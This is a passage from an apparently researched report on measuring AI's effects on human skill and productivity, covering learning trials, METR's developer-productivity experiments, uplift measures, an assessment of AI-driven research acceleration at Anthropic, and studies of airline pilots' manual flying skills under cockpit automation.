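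### Why other trials disagree

Several other trials have found that people learn less with AI. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (Fan, 2026) describes trials by Liu and colleagues with 1,222 participants. People who had used AI later did about 0.42 standard deviations worse without it, and most of the harm was among those who had asked for solutions rather than hints. Barcaui gave 120 people a surprise test after 45 days, and those who had used a chatbot freely scored 11 percentage points lower than those who had studied traditionally.

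*How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) reports weaker evidence from logic puzzles. Between the first phase and the last, the average reward rate rose by 1.95 for people without AI and by 1.32 for those who could get AI help cheaply, a difference that could well be due to chance.

AI can also improve later unaided work. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026), students who had access to AI while learning scored higher on a later test without it. Fan puts the gain at 0.27 standard deviations, and some of it remained a week later. AI access also made students more likely to break the rules on the first test. Excluding the rule-breakers reduced the gain, to as little as 0.15 standard deviations under one definition of a violation.

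The kind of help AI gives probably explains some of this disagreement. In a trial that Fan reviews, Bastani and colleagues randomly gave about 1,000 high-school students an ordinary GPT-4 chatbot, a version that offered hints, or no AI while they practised mathematics. In a later exam without AI, students who had used the ordinary chatbot scored 17% lower than those who had practised without AI. Students who had received hints did not do detectably worse. In a trial by Kumar and colleagues, 968 people practised communicating with empathy while an AI system evaluated and guided them, and they improved by 0.98 standard deviations on most measures.

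Most of this research concerns students and beginners, so it is much more relevant to never-skilling than to the loss of an old skill. Autor registered a trial, *AI & Expertise research with patent lawyers*, to test whether an AI tool for drafting and critiquing patent claims helps lawyers at various levels of expertise acquire skills. Evidence from everyday use is harder to interpret. Fan cites Rismanchian and colleagues, who analyzed 3.2 million interactions on a learning platform and found that after ChatGPT's release, students spent less time on problems that AI could easily do for them. The students then did worse on supervised tests of what they remembered and better on unsupervised ones. The most likely explanation is that some used AI during the unsupervised tests. An employer who tested staff without supervision could likewise record an improvement while the staff's skills declined.

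*AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck* (2026) surveyed people in three waves and describes their skills as eroding. By the third wave, AI consultation for difficult problems had reached 74%, while confidence in solving complex problems independently was 63.6%. These figures show growing reliance on AI, but they do not measure what people can do without it.

### Why workers and managers may not notice

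Someone who gives up a task altogether knows they have stopped practising it. Macnamara and colleagues argue that AI hides the loss of practice, because people keep doing the task and stop practising only some of the thinking behind it. A surgeon whose operations still go well with the software has little reason to wonder how they would go without it. Learners may mistake an AI's explanation or solution for their own understanding.

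The argument is plausible, but Macnamara and colleagues offer it as theory, without new data. The evidence from trials is less clear. In Shen and Tamkin's trial, engineers without AI reported learning more than those with it, so the AI users may have had some sense of what they were missing. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, access to AI raised test scores but did not change how much students thought they knew. People's impressions of their own learning are therefore a poor substitute for a test, whether AI has helped or harmed them.

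Managers usually see only the results of work done with the system. At the accounting firm, neither workers nor managers could tell from these results that the skill had gone. *AI as Teammate* describes deskilling as the most visible kind of harm to skills, because people start to do worse on assessments they used to pass. However, the decline is visible only if someone repeats the assessment with the AI switched off. According to a survey reported by Scientific American, 77% of US physicians and 70% of nurses worry about losing skills through over-reliance on AI, but a hospital cannot tell from a general worry which skills have declined or by how much.

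### What is established and what is inferred

Strong evidence shows that people lose skills they stop using. Randomised trials also show that AI can reduce what beginners learn, especially when it gives them the answers. The claim that experienced professionals lose skills by working with AI is still mostly an inference from those findings, from older kinds of automation, and from a few field studies with conflicting results. Fan concludes that the evidence does not support a claim in either direction about whole populations.

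Even less is known about how people recover lost skills. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* proposes measuring people's skills before deployment, tracking their practice while they use the system, and testing them without it. It also calls for research into how long recovery takes. For now, if people score low without AI after years of using it, an evaluator cannot assume either that the loss is permanent or that a week's practice would reverse it.

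## Software development: changed tasks and a shrinking control group

Evaluators need people who agree to work without AI to measure how well people work without it, and programmers who will do so are becoming scarce. METR (Model Evaluation & Threat Research), a nonprofit that tests AI models, ran a randomised trial of AI coding tools in early 2025. When it repeated the experiment later that year, so many programmers avoided working without AI that METR did not trust the result.

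### The early-2025 trial

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes METR's first trial. METR recruited 16 experienced developers of open-source software (programs whose code anyone can read and reuse) and paid them $150 an hour. They had worked on their projects for five years on average. Each developer listed real tasks from their project, such as bugs to fix, and forecast how long each task would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then decided whether the developer could use AI for that task. When AI was allowed, developers mostly used Cursor Pro, a code editor with built-in AI, running Anthropic's Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

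The trial covered 246 tasks, which took two hours on average. Developers took 19% longer when they could use AI, with a confidence interval of 2% to 39%. They had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and after the trial they still believed it had cut their time by 20%. Among outside experts, economists predicted that AI would cut the time by 39%, and machine learning researchers predicted 38%.

Most earlier field studies counted lines of code or finished changes, and both can rise without more work getting done. AI may write longer code for the same purpose, and developers may split one change into several. Becker and colleagues avoided this problem by having developers define each task before a coin flip decided whether they could use AI, so the task was the same either way.

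The 19% is an estimate of the current benefit, which was negative for these developers in early 2025. Only 44% of them had used Cursor before, so their unaided work was probably still close to the pre-AI baseline. They also knew their projects unusually well, so AI had less to add, and the tools have improved greatly since. The gap of about 40 percentage points between what developers believed and what Becker and colleagues measured matters more today, because many newer estimates rely on developers' beliefs.

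### The late-2025 repeat

METR started the second trial in August 2025 with 57 developers, 10 from the first trial and 47 new ones from a wider range of projects. They worked on more than 800 tasks. By then many programmers were using agents, AI programs such as Claude Code that write, run and correct code on their own. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, February 2026) reports the results.

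| Developers | Change in task time with access to AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2025, all 16 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Late 2025, ten returning | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| Late 2025, 47 new | −4% | −15% to +9% |

Both later intervals include zero, so neither result rules out that AI made no difference. The change from +19% to −18% is harder to explain by chance. If there had been no real change, a gap this large would occur about one time in 40, according to a rough calculation that treats the two estimates as independent. However, the first estimate includes six developers who did not return.

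METR (2026) nevertheless calls the data an unreliable signal of what AI now does for developers. More of the developers it approached said they would not want to do half their work without AI. Of those who took part, 30% to 50% said they had withheld some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI. One avoided tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 hours without it. Another compared working without AI to walking across a city after getting used to Uber. That developer may have lost some skill or just patience with slow work, and the trial could not show which.

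Lower pay could also explain the refusals. METR had cut its rate from $150 to $50 an hour, and some developers who turned down $50 might have accepted $150. From its interviews and surveys, METR concluded that higher expectations of AI were the main cause and that lower pay probably contributed. Expectations and pay changed at the same time, so the trial cannot separate their effects. METR could measure the effect of pay by randomly assigning the rates it offers developers.

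If low pay was the main reason the control group shrank, paying more would restore it, but the cost rises as AI improves. At $50 an hour, a task that takes two hours with AI and 20 without it costs the researchers $100 in the AI group and $1,000 in the control group.

### How missing tasks hide a benefit

Suppose that AI saves 10% of the time on 60% of a developer's tasks and 70% of the time on the other 40%, and that all the tasks take equally long without AI. The true average saving is:

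0.6 × 10% + 0.4 × 70% = 34%

The researchers will find a saving of 10% if the developer withholds every task in the second group, and 25% if the developer withholds half of them. Recruiting more developers who behave the same way would make the estimate more precise without removing the bias. Statistical adjustment cannot fix the first case either, because the data lack overlap, meaning that nobody in the trial does the second kind of task without AI.

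METR's figure of 30% to 50% is the share of developers who withheld some tasks, and the share of tasks they withheld could be much smaller. METR believes that the missing developers and tasks are a minority, which would limit the bias. But it notes that the developers it failed to recruit are probably those who rely on AI most.

METR considers its estimates a likely lower bound on the true gains. That holds only if developers can roughly tell which tasks AI will speed up, and in the first trial their forecasts were badly wrong. If their expectations were unrelated to the real savings, withholding the tasks they thought most promising would not bias the average. Still, a developer who expects AI to cut a task from 20 hours to two would have to be very wrong for it to save no time. METR is probably right about the direction of the bias but cannot determine its size from the data.

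Abandoning a task after the coin flip is worse than withholding it beforehand, because withholding still leaves a fair comparison for the remaining tasks. Some developers were less likely to finish tasks that they had to do without AI, and one finished none of them. For example, a developer might have two sets of four similar tasks. With AI, the tasks in one set take 1, 1, 1 and 3 hours, an average of 1.5. Without AI, those in the other set would take 1, 1, 1 and 9 hours, an average of 3, so AI halves the average time. But if the developer gives up on the nine-hour task, the average without AI drops to one hour, and AI appears to make the work take 50% longer.

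Two further problems affected even the tasks that developers finished. Some developers worked on something else while an agent was running and had trouble saying how long each task took. Some also produced work of a different quality with AI, for example with more tests or documentation, so the times with and without AI were not always for equivalent work.

METR has considered assigning each developer to work either always with AI or always without it. Developers would then have less reason to withhold particular tasks, but even more reason to refuse to take part. Giving everyone the same task would leave developers no choice of tasks. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) reports a pilot of this kind, but the pilot compared people using one AI model with people using another and had no group working without AI.

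Company records can provide a control group without recruiting volunteers. In *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, Chen and Stratton (2026) used data from 718 firms that adopted AI coding tools at different times. In such a design, firms that have not yet adopted the tools serve as the control group for those that have. The tools made coding more productive, but software output did not rise to match. With agents, code review became the bottleneck. Reviews took longer, and more changes needed revision. This control group is shrinking too as firms adopt the tools, and the firms that remain in it may differ from the rest.

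### When the work itself changes

AI also changes which tasks programmers choose. With AI, they may spend an afternoon building a tool that nobody would have spent a week building without it, so the mix of work in 2026 differs from the mix in 2021. An evaluator measuring how much AI speeds up programmers has to decide which mix of tasks to time.

A note by METR distinguishes three measures of uplift, the factor by which AI raises productivity. Uplift on old tasks is the time that people's pre-AI mix of tasks takes without AI, divided by the time it takes with AI. Uplift on new tasks is the same ratio for the mix they choose once they have AI. Uplift in value is the value of what they produce with AI, divided by the value of what they produced before. Under some simplifying assumptions:

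uplift on old tasks ≤ uplift in value ≤ uplift on new tasks

In METR's example, an engineer works eight hours a day writing documents and pull requests (proposed code changes). AI doubles the speed of writing pull requests but does not speed up writing documents.

| | Hours each, before AI | Number a day, before AI | Hours each, with AI | Number a day, with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Documents | 1 | 4 | 1 | 4 |
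| Pull requests | 1 | 4 | ½ | 8 |

The old mix of four documents and four pull requests took eight hours before AI and would take six with it, so uplift on old tasks is 8/6, or +33%. The new mix of four documents and eight pull requests takes eight hours with AI and would have taken 12 without it, so uplift on new tasks is 12/8, or +50%.

The engineer's choices imply that the uplift in value lies between these figures. With AI, the engineer could have done a third more of the old mix in the same eight hours, for a third more value. The engineer chose a new mix instead, so the new mix must be worth at least that much, and value rose by at least 33%. Before AI, the engineer could have done two thirds of the new mix in eight hours, for two thirds of its value. The engineer chose the old mix instead, so the old mix must be worth at least that much, and value rose by at most 50%.

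*Formal Uplift* (Cunningham and Whitfill, 2026) gives the general proof, which economists have long used to study how price changes affect the cost of living. It assumes that people choose the most valuable mix of tasks they have time for, and that doubling the amount of every task doubles the total value. The engineer must also know how much AI helps with each task.

The gap between the two bounds depends on how much AI changes the time one task takes relative to another. If value is the square root of the number of documents times the number of pull requests, which is one of METR's illustrations, the engineer's uplift in value is 41%. If pull requests instead took five hours before AI and one hour with it, uplift would be 67% on old tasks, 124% in value and 200% on new tasks. Three evaluators could each correctly report a different one of these numbers for the same engineer.

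The order can reverse when people misjudge what AI does for them, as the developers in METR's first trial did. Suppose AI halves the time for documents and does not speed up pull requests, but the engineer believes the opposite and switches to two documents and seven pull requests a day. Uplift on old tasks is still 33%. The new mix takes eight hours with AI and would have taken nine without it, so uplift on new tasks is only about 13%. By the square-root measure, the value of the day's work falls by about 6%. METR adds that people may also choose tasks to learn a new tool, and that there is no single correct way to divide work into tasks.

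Skill loss can also inflate measured uplift. METR's definitions use the time that tasks took people before they had AI, but an evaluator who times the new tasks today will use engineers who may be out of practice. If each pull request now takes them 75 minutes unaided instead of 60, the new mix takes 14 hours without AI, and the measured uplift rises from 50% to 75% even though the engineer produces no more with AI than before.

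Cunningham and Whitfill call work that people do only because AI has made it quick "Cadillac tasks". One of them began building personal apps once Claude could produce a working one from a single request. An app that would have taken him months now takes minutes, so the uplift on this task is very large. But he had built almost no apps before, which suggests that they were never worth much to him. For Cadillac tasks, uplift on new tasks can exceed uplift in value by any factor.

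The same problem can arise when an evaluator starts from the old tasks. METR discusses an estimate by Tamkin and McCrory (2025) that using Claude raises productivity across the economy by about 17%. They found that people regularly used Claude for about 11% of the tasks on a standard occupational list, weighted by wages. They then had a language model estimate how long each request would have taken without Claude, and calculated a time saving of 80%. But people ask Claude for the jobs it does well. Someone may translate a paragraph five times faster with it and still spend as long as before on the rest of their translation work. METR therefore thinks the estimate is probably too high.

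### Asking workers what AI adds

Surveys need no control group because each respondent supplies the human baseline by imagining the same job without AI. Between February and April 2026, METR surveyed 349 technical workers, including software engineers, academics and company founders. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI as without it. METR also asked three differently worded questions about the value of their work, and the median answers ranged from 1.4 to 2 times as much value with AI as without it.

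The order of these answers fits the inequality, since people asked about speed probably think of the tasks they do now. METR describes an academic who spends a tenth of the working week on a website that would have taken 30 times as long without AI. That alone gives a speed gain of 3.9 times (0.9 + 0.1 × 30), even if the website hardly matters to the research.

There are good reasons to doubt the size of the reported gains. METR asked respondents how long it would have taken them to deliver equally valuable work without AI, and what fraction of the value they would have produced without it. It designed the two questions so that the answers should roughly agree (twice as long would match half the value), but they noticeably did not. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed replied, and they may have had unusually strong views on AI. Seven respondents claimed gains of at least ten times on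 two or more value questions. METR could check the public work of two of them, and was confident that both had overstated the change.

METR's own staff reported the smallest gains of any group. They knew about the first trial, and METR leans towards thinking this made their answers more accurate, though they may have overcorrected or done different work. The median respondent recalled a gain of 1.3 times for March 2025, midway through the months when METR's trial measured a slowdown. The trial covered very different people and measured time rather than value, so the two results do not strictly contradict each other. But the developers in the trial wrongly believed they had gained by close to 1.3 times.

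The respondents had programmed for 12 years on average and had used AI for 19 months, so most could at least remember working without it. Programmers who learned the job with AI will have no such memory, so their answers about working without it will be guesses.

Anthropic has used staff surveys to help assess whether its models could automate research. When METR reviewed the company's February 2026 risk report, it objected to the survey's small sample, framing and coarse answer options, and found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". In a survey that March, the median estimate from Anthropic's staff was a fourfold increase in output. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* takes this to mean that Anthropic would be indifferent between its present situation and one in which nobody had AI but every technical employee did four hours'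 work in each hour, including meetings and thinking. The author considers a gain of that size very unlikely.

### Inferring productivity from code

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Its summary instead gives the comparison period as 2021 to 2025. Output per engineer was flat from 2021 to 2024, so using all four years as the baseline gives about the same result as using 2024 alone. Including 2025 would raise the baseline, because output began to climb that year. Anthropic says the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the real gain in productivity.

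Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, tried to work out what eight times as much code implies for research. Others at METR disagree with his assumptions. His simplest model treats research output Y as a product of code and everything else, such as planning experiments and writing:

Y = (code)^β × (other work)^(1 − β)

Here β is the share of time that researchers spent coding before AI. If code output rises by a factor M and other work stays the same, research output rises by a factor of M^β. Kwa sets β at one half. With M = 8, the uplift is 8^0.5, or 2.83.

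This model assumes that researchers keep spending the same share of their time on code. Kwa also tried versions in which they shift their time, and the uplift stayed between 2.75 and 2.91. If code is a poor substitute for other work, researchers will spend less time coding as it gets faster, so they must have become about 23 times faster at coding to produce eight times as much code. If it is a good substitute, they will spend more time coding, and a speed-up of about five times is enough.

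Correcting for verbosity makes more difference. When ten developers in METR's first trial could use AI, their completed changes contained between 1.22 and 2.57 times as many added lines as when they could not. Kwa uses a central estimate of 1.83, which he calls "sketchy", and dividing by it reduces the eightfold increase to 4.4. A version of the model in which AI speeds up routine code more than important code then gives an uplift of 1.84 to 2.08. The correction is a guess, because today's models may write longer or shorter code than those of early 2025.

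The share of time spent coding matters just as much. Kwa acknowledges that he is unsure of it but keeps it at one half throughout. Putting other values into his simplest formula gives:

| Time spent coding before AI | Uplift from 8 times the code | Uplift after correcting for verbosity |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 1.9 | 1.6 |
| 50% | 2.8 | 2.1 |
| 70% | 4.3 | 2.8 |

Kwa's central estimate is about 2.5. This may be too low, because the model assumes AI helps only with coding. But it could also be too high, because the model assumes that researchers divide their time sensibly, and Kwa reports that METR's staff now generate plenty of code they would never have bothered to write by hand. The code review bottleneck that Chen and Stratton found is another reason for caution, because code awaiting review does not yet advance research.

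Progress in AI also depends on computing power, so even a correct figure for researchers would not measure how much faster the company advances. Using a formula proposed by Ryan Greenblatt, Kwa estimates that an uplift of 2.83 for researchers would speed up research and development as a whole by a factor of only 1.77.

### Measuring Anthropic against its own past

From 12 August to 29 October 2026, METR examined internal data and interviewed employees at Anthropic to measure how quickly the company's models were improving. Chan and Huamani (2026) reported for the Associated Press, in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, that METR estimated the models were getting better at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, and believed that help from AI explained much of this.

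The baseline was Anthropic's own rate of progress from March 2024 to October 2025. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that scores on an index combining many benchmarks had risen 1.9 times as fast since then, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses of the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. METR also drew on other evidence for its overall judgement, and said that 1.3 or 3 times would not surprise it.

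The baseline period already included some AI use. Anthropic says its staff used chatbots for parts of their work from 2023 and coding agents from 2025. Kwa notes that code output per person had already reached 2.5 times its old level in the last quarter of 2025, just after the period ended. The 1.9 figure therefore compares heavy AI use with lighter use. If AI had already made progress 10% faster during the baseline period, the current rate would be about 2.1 times (1.9 × 1.1) the rate without AI.

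The baseline may also have been too low because Anthropic went through a relatively slow stretch before late 2025, as Brinsa (2026) notes in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*. This could make the later acceleration look larger than it was. When METR included models from all developers, its estimate fell to 1.4.

Small differences in the baseline matter because Anthropic has tied a formal threshold to a doubling of the rate of progress. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains that the company's safety policy compares current progress with the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, and requires that AI plausibly be the cause. Choosing the fastest earlier period makes the threshold harder to reach than METR's baseline would, while excluding periods with substantial AI help makes it easier. Cotra, who works at METR but not on this assessment,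 believes Anthropic has already crossed the threshold. In August the company had said publicly that AI was not yet speeding up its research by a factor of two. According to Brinsa, the company's central estimate in the private version of that report was just below two, and it considered it plausible that the true figure was higher.

METR attributed roughly 80% of the acceleration to AI, with substantial uncertainty. If that means 80% of the extra 0.9, progress without the added help from AI would have been about 1.2 times as fast as before. The estimate rests on judgement, since no group of Anthropic researchers did the same work without AI. EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) reports that METR had no decisive evidence about AI's role and that Anthropic's staff disagreed about it. In informal polls, staff said on average that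 the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work, but METR gave these answers little weight.

Outsiders cannot check the judgement. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to withhold information that could help competitors. Bot Mutiny lists estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks among the redacted material. Estimating how fast Anthropic would have advanced without AI requires both.

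## Aviation: what is known about pilots' manual flying

Within about a year, METR ran short of programmers willing to work without AI. Airlines lost most of their equivalent group, pilots who always fly without automation, much earlier. Automated cockpits began to replace older ones in the late 1970s, and most airliners in developed countries now have them. Researchers can still switch the automation off in a simulator and see how pilots manage, but almost all airline pilots now use it at work.

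Most of this automation is not AI in the modern sense. An autopilot follows rules engineers wrote in advance and does not learn from data. Studies of pilots therefore cannot show how quickly a doctor or programmer would lose a skill by using AI. They are useful because the pilot's job changed in a similar way, from doing the work to supervising it, and because researchers had to measure manual skill after the change.

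### What pilots still do by hand

*The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (Casner, Geven and colleagues, 2014) describes the main automated systems in the cockpit. The autopilot moves the controls, and the autothrottle sets the engine power. The flight director calculates and displays the necessary control movements, which a pilot can still follow with the autopilot off. The flight management computer stores the route, tracks the aircraft's position and starts each new leg automatically. An alerting system monitors the instruments for faults. "Manual flying" can therefore mean moving the controls as the flight director indicates, or flying without any of these systems.

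Airline pilots usually engage the autopilot soon after take-off and take over again shortly before landing. For *The Loss of Manual Flying Skills in Pilots of Highly Automated Airliners*, Ebbatson (2009) asked 66 Boeing 737 pilots about their previous month. On average, they had made 25 flights but only three approaches in which they disconnected the autopilot before or soon after the final descent began. Casner and colleagues surveyed 16 Boeing 747 pilots. Eleven said they at least sometimes practised with the autopilot off and the flight director on. Only two ever practised with both off, and none practised navigating by radio beacon without the computer.

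### Hand control held up better than navigation

Casner and colleagues then tested the same 16 pilots, who averaged almost 18,000 flying hours, in a simulator at a NASA research centre. To test how well they flew by hand, the researchers had them follow a programmed route with different systems switched off. During the arrival, pilots strayed more than 10 knots from 8% of assigned speeds with the autopilot on, 23% with only the flight director and autothrottle, and 15% with neither autopilot nor flight director. These differences could be due to chance, but with 48 speed assignments in each condition, the test could also have missed a moderate loss of skill.

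Navigation went much worse. Without the flight management computer, the pilots had to navigate by chart and radio beacons. Almost all tuned the beacon correctly and flew to it, so they still knew how to work the equipment. But four failed to make a descent that they had just read aloud from the chart. Pilots must break off a landing at a set point if they cannot see the runway, and seven misjudged that point by at least two nautical miles. Three went below the lowest permitted altitude. Only one pilot finished without such an error.

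The researchers also secretly disabled the alerting system and introduced three instrument faults. The last fault made every airspeed reading in the cockpit wrong.

| Hidden fault | Pilots who said something was wrong | Checked other instruments | Strayed off altitude or heading, or came close to a stall | Identified the fault |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow altimeter | 100% | 69% | 75% | 81% |
| Skewed heading indicator | 94% | 63% | 38% | 56% |
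| Blocked airspeed system | 100% | 94% | 94% | 94% |

In a stall, the wings lose lift because they meet the air at too steep an angle. With the airspeed system blocked, 15 of the 16 pilots set off the stall warning, and eight did so at least four times. Pilots who said their airline's training included practice with puzzling instrument readings did no better than the rest.

These tests measure the present unaided baseline. Casner and colleagues go further and attribute the navigation errors to forgetting. This is plausible, since all 16 pilots had once trained extensively in radio navigation and none still practised it. But nobody knows how many of them would have flown the same exercise without errors when they were in practice. Pilots used to much simpler cockpits could fail the airspeed test too. In December 1974, ice blocked the airspeed probes of a Northwest Orient Boeing 727, and its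 crew pulled the nose up, stalled and crashed.

The pilots whose thoughts wandered from the flight more often also made more navigation errors (a correlation of 0.56). Casner and colleagues suggest that pilots may keep their thinking skills if they closely follow what the automation is doing. But some people may simply concentrate less well than others, with or without automation.

### Comparing pilots with more and less practice

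In 1995, Veillette could still find a comparison group for pilots of highly automated aircraft. According to Ebbatson, Veillette tested pilots of two versions of the same basic jet, one with electromechanical instruments and little automation, the other with computer displays and extensive automation. Pilots used to the more automated version flew less accurately by hand. The other pilots came close to a baseline of maintained manual skill, because they did a similar job in the same period with much less automation. However, Veillette did not collect detailed records of each pilot's experience, so the groups may have differed in other ways.

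Ebbatson studied only pilots of automated aircraft and compared those with more manual practice to those with less. In a simulator, the 66 pilots flew a crosswind approach with one engine shut down and no autopilot, autothrottle or flight director. Cloud then hid the runway, and they had to climb away. Examiners rated 22% of the pilots as tolerable but weak, although all of them had just passed their annual licence check. Total flying hours did not predict performance, but pilots who had flown more manual approaches in the past month held their speed more steadily (a correlation of 0.44).

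Ebbatson concluded that recent practice matters more than manual experience over a whole career, but the figures support this only weakly. Recent practice was significantly related to 12 of about 74 measures and career experience to six, but the published p-values match a one-sided test for recent practice and a stricter two-sided test for career experience. With two-sided tests for both, recent practice is significantly related to five measures and career experience to six, when chance would produce about four for each. Recent practice was, however, related to how accurately the aircraft flew, whereas career experience was related only to how the pilots moved the controls, which is a better argument for the conclusion. But pilots who already flew well may have chosen to fly by hand more often.

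*A Flight Simulator Study to Evaluate Manual Flying Skills of Airline Pilots* (Haslbeck, Kirchner and colleagues, 2014) compared two groups that differed much more in recent practice. The 27 long-haul captains had made 3.4 landings on average in the past 30 days, and the 30 short-haul first officers (co-pilots) had made 16.6. The airline assigned nearly all of them to the study at random, which matters because confident pilots are more likely to volunteer. On a hand-flown approach, the captains' typical deviation from the ideal path was more than twice that of the first officers. But the captains were also 20 years older on average and flew a much heavier aircraft, and their latest simulator training had concentrated on decisions rather than manual flying.

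*Flying the Needles* (Haslbeck and Hoermann, 2016) tested 126 randomly selected pilots, including captains and first officers from both long-haul and short-haul fleets, to separate the effect of rank from that of practice. Fleet predicted accuracy better than rank did, and recent practice predicted it better than total experience or time since flight school. This is the best evidence that pilots get worse at manual flying when they seldom do it. The result can be reconciled with that of Casner and colleagues, who counted only large errors, because a pilot can become less precise without making more of them.

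The gap between the long-haul and short-haul fleets does not measure how much manual flying skill pilots have lost to automation. Long-haul pilots would make fewer landings than short-haul pilots even without autopilots. Short-haul pilots also use automation for most of each flight, so they are not a baseline of maintained skill. If they have lost some skill too, comparing the two fleets will miss the loss they share.

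Licensing limits provide a fixed standard. Nine of the 57 pilots in the 2014 study (16%) flew outside these limits, seven captains and two first officers. Results depend on when pilots take the test. Ebbatson's pilots had just spent hours in the simulator for their licence check, so they had probably warmed up. The Flight Safety Foundation describes a study of 30 US airline pilots that instead used "first look" data, from manoeuvres that pilots flew without a briefing. That is closer to what a pilot faces when the autopilot disconnects without warning.

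### Why accident records cannot fill the gap

*Ergonomics and Cognition in Manual and Automated Flight* notes that highly automated airliners generally have a better safety record than the generation before them. Automation is only one possible cause of this improvement. Over the same decades, engines became more reliable, aircraft gained systems that warn of high ground and other traffic, and training and air traffic control improved. Because the safety record reflects only the net effect of such changes, manual skill could have declined throughout this period while the accident rate fell.

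Counting only the accidents that involve poor handling does not solve the problem. Ebbatson cites a review by the UK Civil Aviation Authority in which handling was a causal factor in 29% of fatal accidents to large public transport aircraft worldwide from 1997 to 2006. The review did not define handling precisely, so the figure may include commands that pilots gave through the autopilot. The share can also rise because other causes have become rarer. To calculate an error rate, an evaluator would need to know how many hours pilots flew by hand and how difficult that flying was.

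The difficulty of the flying matters because automation, as Bainbridge noticed, often leaves people the hardest parts of the work. Suppose that pilots make one serious handling error in every 1,000 easy hours of manual flying and one in every 10 hard hours. If they fly 990 easy hours and 10 hard ones by hand, they will make about two errors. If automation then takes over 980 of the easy hours, they will make about one error in the 20 hours they still fly by hand. Their error rate per manual hour is now about 25 times as high, although they are as skilled as before and make about half as many errors in total.

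Air France flight 447 crashed after its pilots suddenly had to fly by hand. On 1 June 2009, the Airbus A330 was flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris, at 35,000 feet over the Atlantic, when ice crystals blocked its airspeed probes. According to the 2012 final report of the BEA, France's accident investigation authority, the autopilot and automatic thrust disconnected, and the flight controls switched to a mode with less protection against stalling. The pilot at the controls pulled the nose up, and the aircraft climbed to about 38,000 feet, lost speed and stalled. The airspeed readings recovered within about a minute, but the crew never recognised the stall. The aircraft hit the sea less than four and a half minutes after the autopilot disconnected, killing all 228 people on board.

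Haslbeck and colleagues cite the crash as a prominent sign of poor manual flying skills. The BEA found that the two co-pilots had received no training in flying by hand at high altitude, or in handling unreliable airspeed readings there, so their failure cannot be attributed to losing those skills. One accident also cannot show how often crews fail in this situation, and the BEA examined earlier flights that had lost their airspeed readings in cruise and landed safely. To judge whether automation had made pilots worse at handling this emergency, an investigator would need to know how a crew with regular manual practice would have handled it.

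### What regulators did

*Manual Flight Operations* (2013), a safety alert from the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), reports that an analysis of flight data, incidents and accidents found an increase in manual handling errors. The FAA warned that continuous use of automation could weaken a pilot's ability to recover an aircraft quickly, and encouraged airlines to let pilots fly by hand when the workload was low. The alert does not include the size of the increase or how much manual flying the analysis covered. Without those figures, an airline could not tell whether pilots had become less skilled or had met harder situations.

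In January 2016, the inspector general of the US Department of Transportation reported that the FAA lacked an adequate process for assessing how well pilots could monitor automation and fly by hand, and that it would have had difficulty determining how often airline pilots flew manually. The FAA had been encouraging pilots to practice manual flying more without good data on how much they practiced or how skilled they were.

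The FAA continued to rely mainly on advice. In 2017 it issued another alert, which encouraged crews to weigh the risks of each situation when deciding when to fly by hand, according to AeroSafety World's *Maintaining Manual Skills* (2017). In November 2022 it issued an advisory circular on flightpath management, which covers manual flying, the use of automation and the monitoring of both, and advises airlines to give pilots regular chances to practise. Such advice may well preserve skill, but a baseline also requires someone to record how well the pilots fly.

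### Measuring one pilot against two

European regulators have had to choose a baseline for a different decision. Aircraft manufacturers proposed that one pilot could fly an airliner alone during the cruise while the other slept. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) commissioned a group led by the Royal Netherlands Aerospace Centre to study whether this could offer "an equivalent level of safety" to today's flights. *Final Report on Risk Assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs* (Rutten, Zon and Roelen, 2025) brings together the results.

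They compared the proposal with current flights, which have two pilots and all of today's automation. This is a previous-system baseline, so pilots' manual skill matters only as far as it affects the safety of those flights.

Accident rates could not show whether flying with one pilot in the cruise is as safe as flying with two. Suppose that two-pilot airliners have one fatal accident in every five million flights. Even if flights with a single pilot in the cruise had no fatal accidents, it would take about 15 million of them to show with 95% confidence that their rate was no higher. Rutten and colleagues instead considered what would change with only one pilot at the controls in scenarios such as an engine failure, a fire or a sick passenger. They drew on a survey, interviews and experiments in A320 and A350 simulators. EASA describes the A350 experiments as providing "a qualitative assessment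 of the reachable level of safety", so nobody set the numerical margin that a non-inferiority test requires for how much worse the new arrangement could be.

The lack of a colleague to check decisions came up repeatedly across scenarios. In one experiment, a lone pilot dealing with a medical emergency chose an unsuitable airport, and the crew corrected the mistake only after the second pilot returned. In another, crews handled an engine fire equally well whether or not they had just cut short a period with one pilot resting. However, the resting pilot was already awake and back in the cockpit when the fire began, so the experiment did not test an emergency that starts while one pilot is asleep. If the cabin lost pressure at 35,000 feet, a sleeping pilot might have only 15 seconds to wake up, realise what was happening and put on an oxygen mask.

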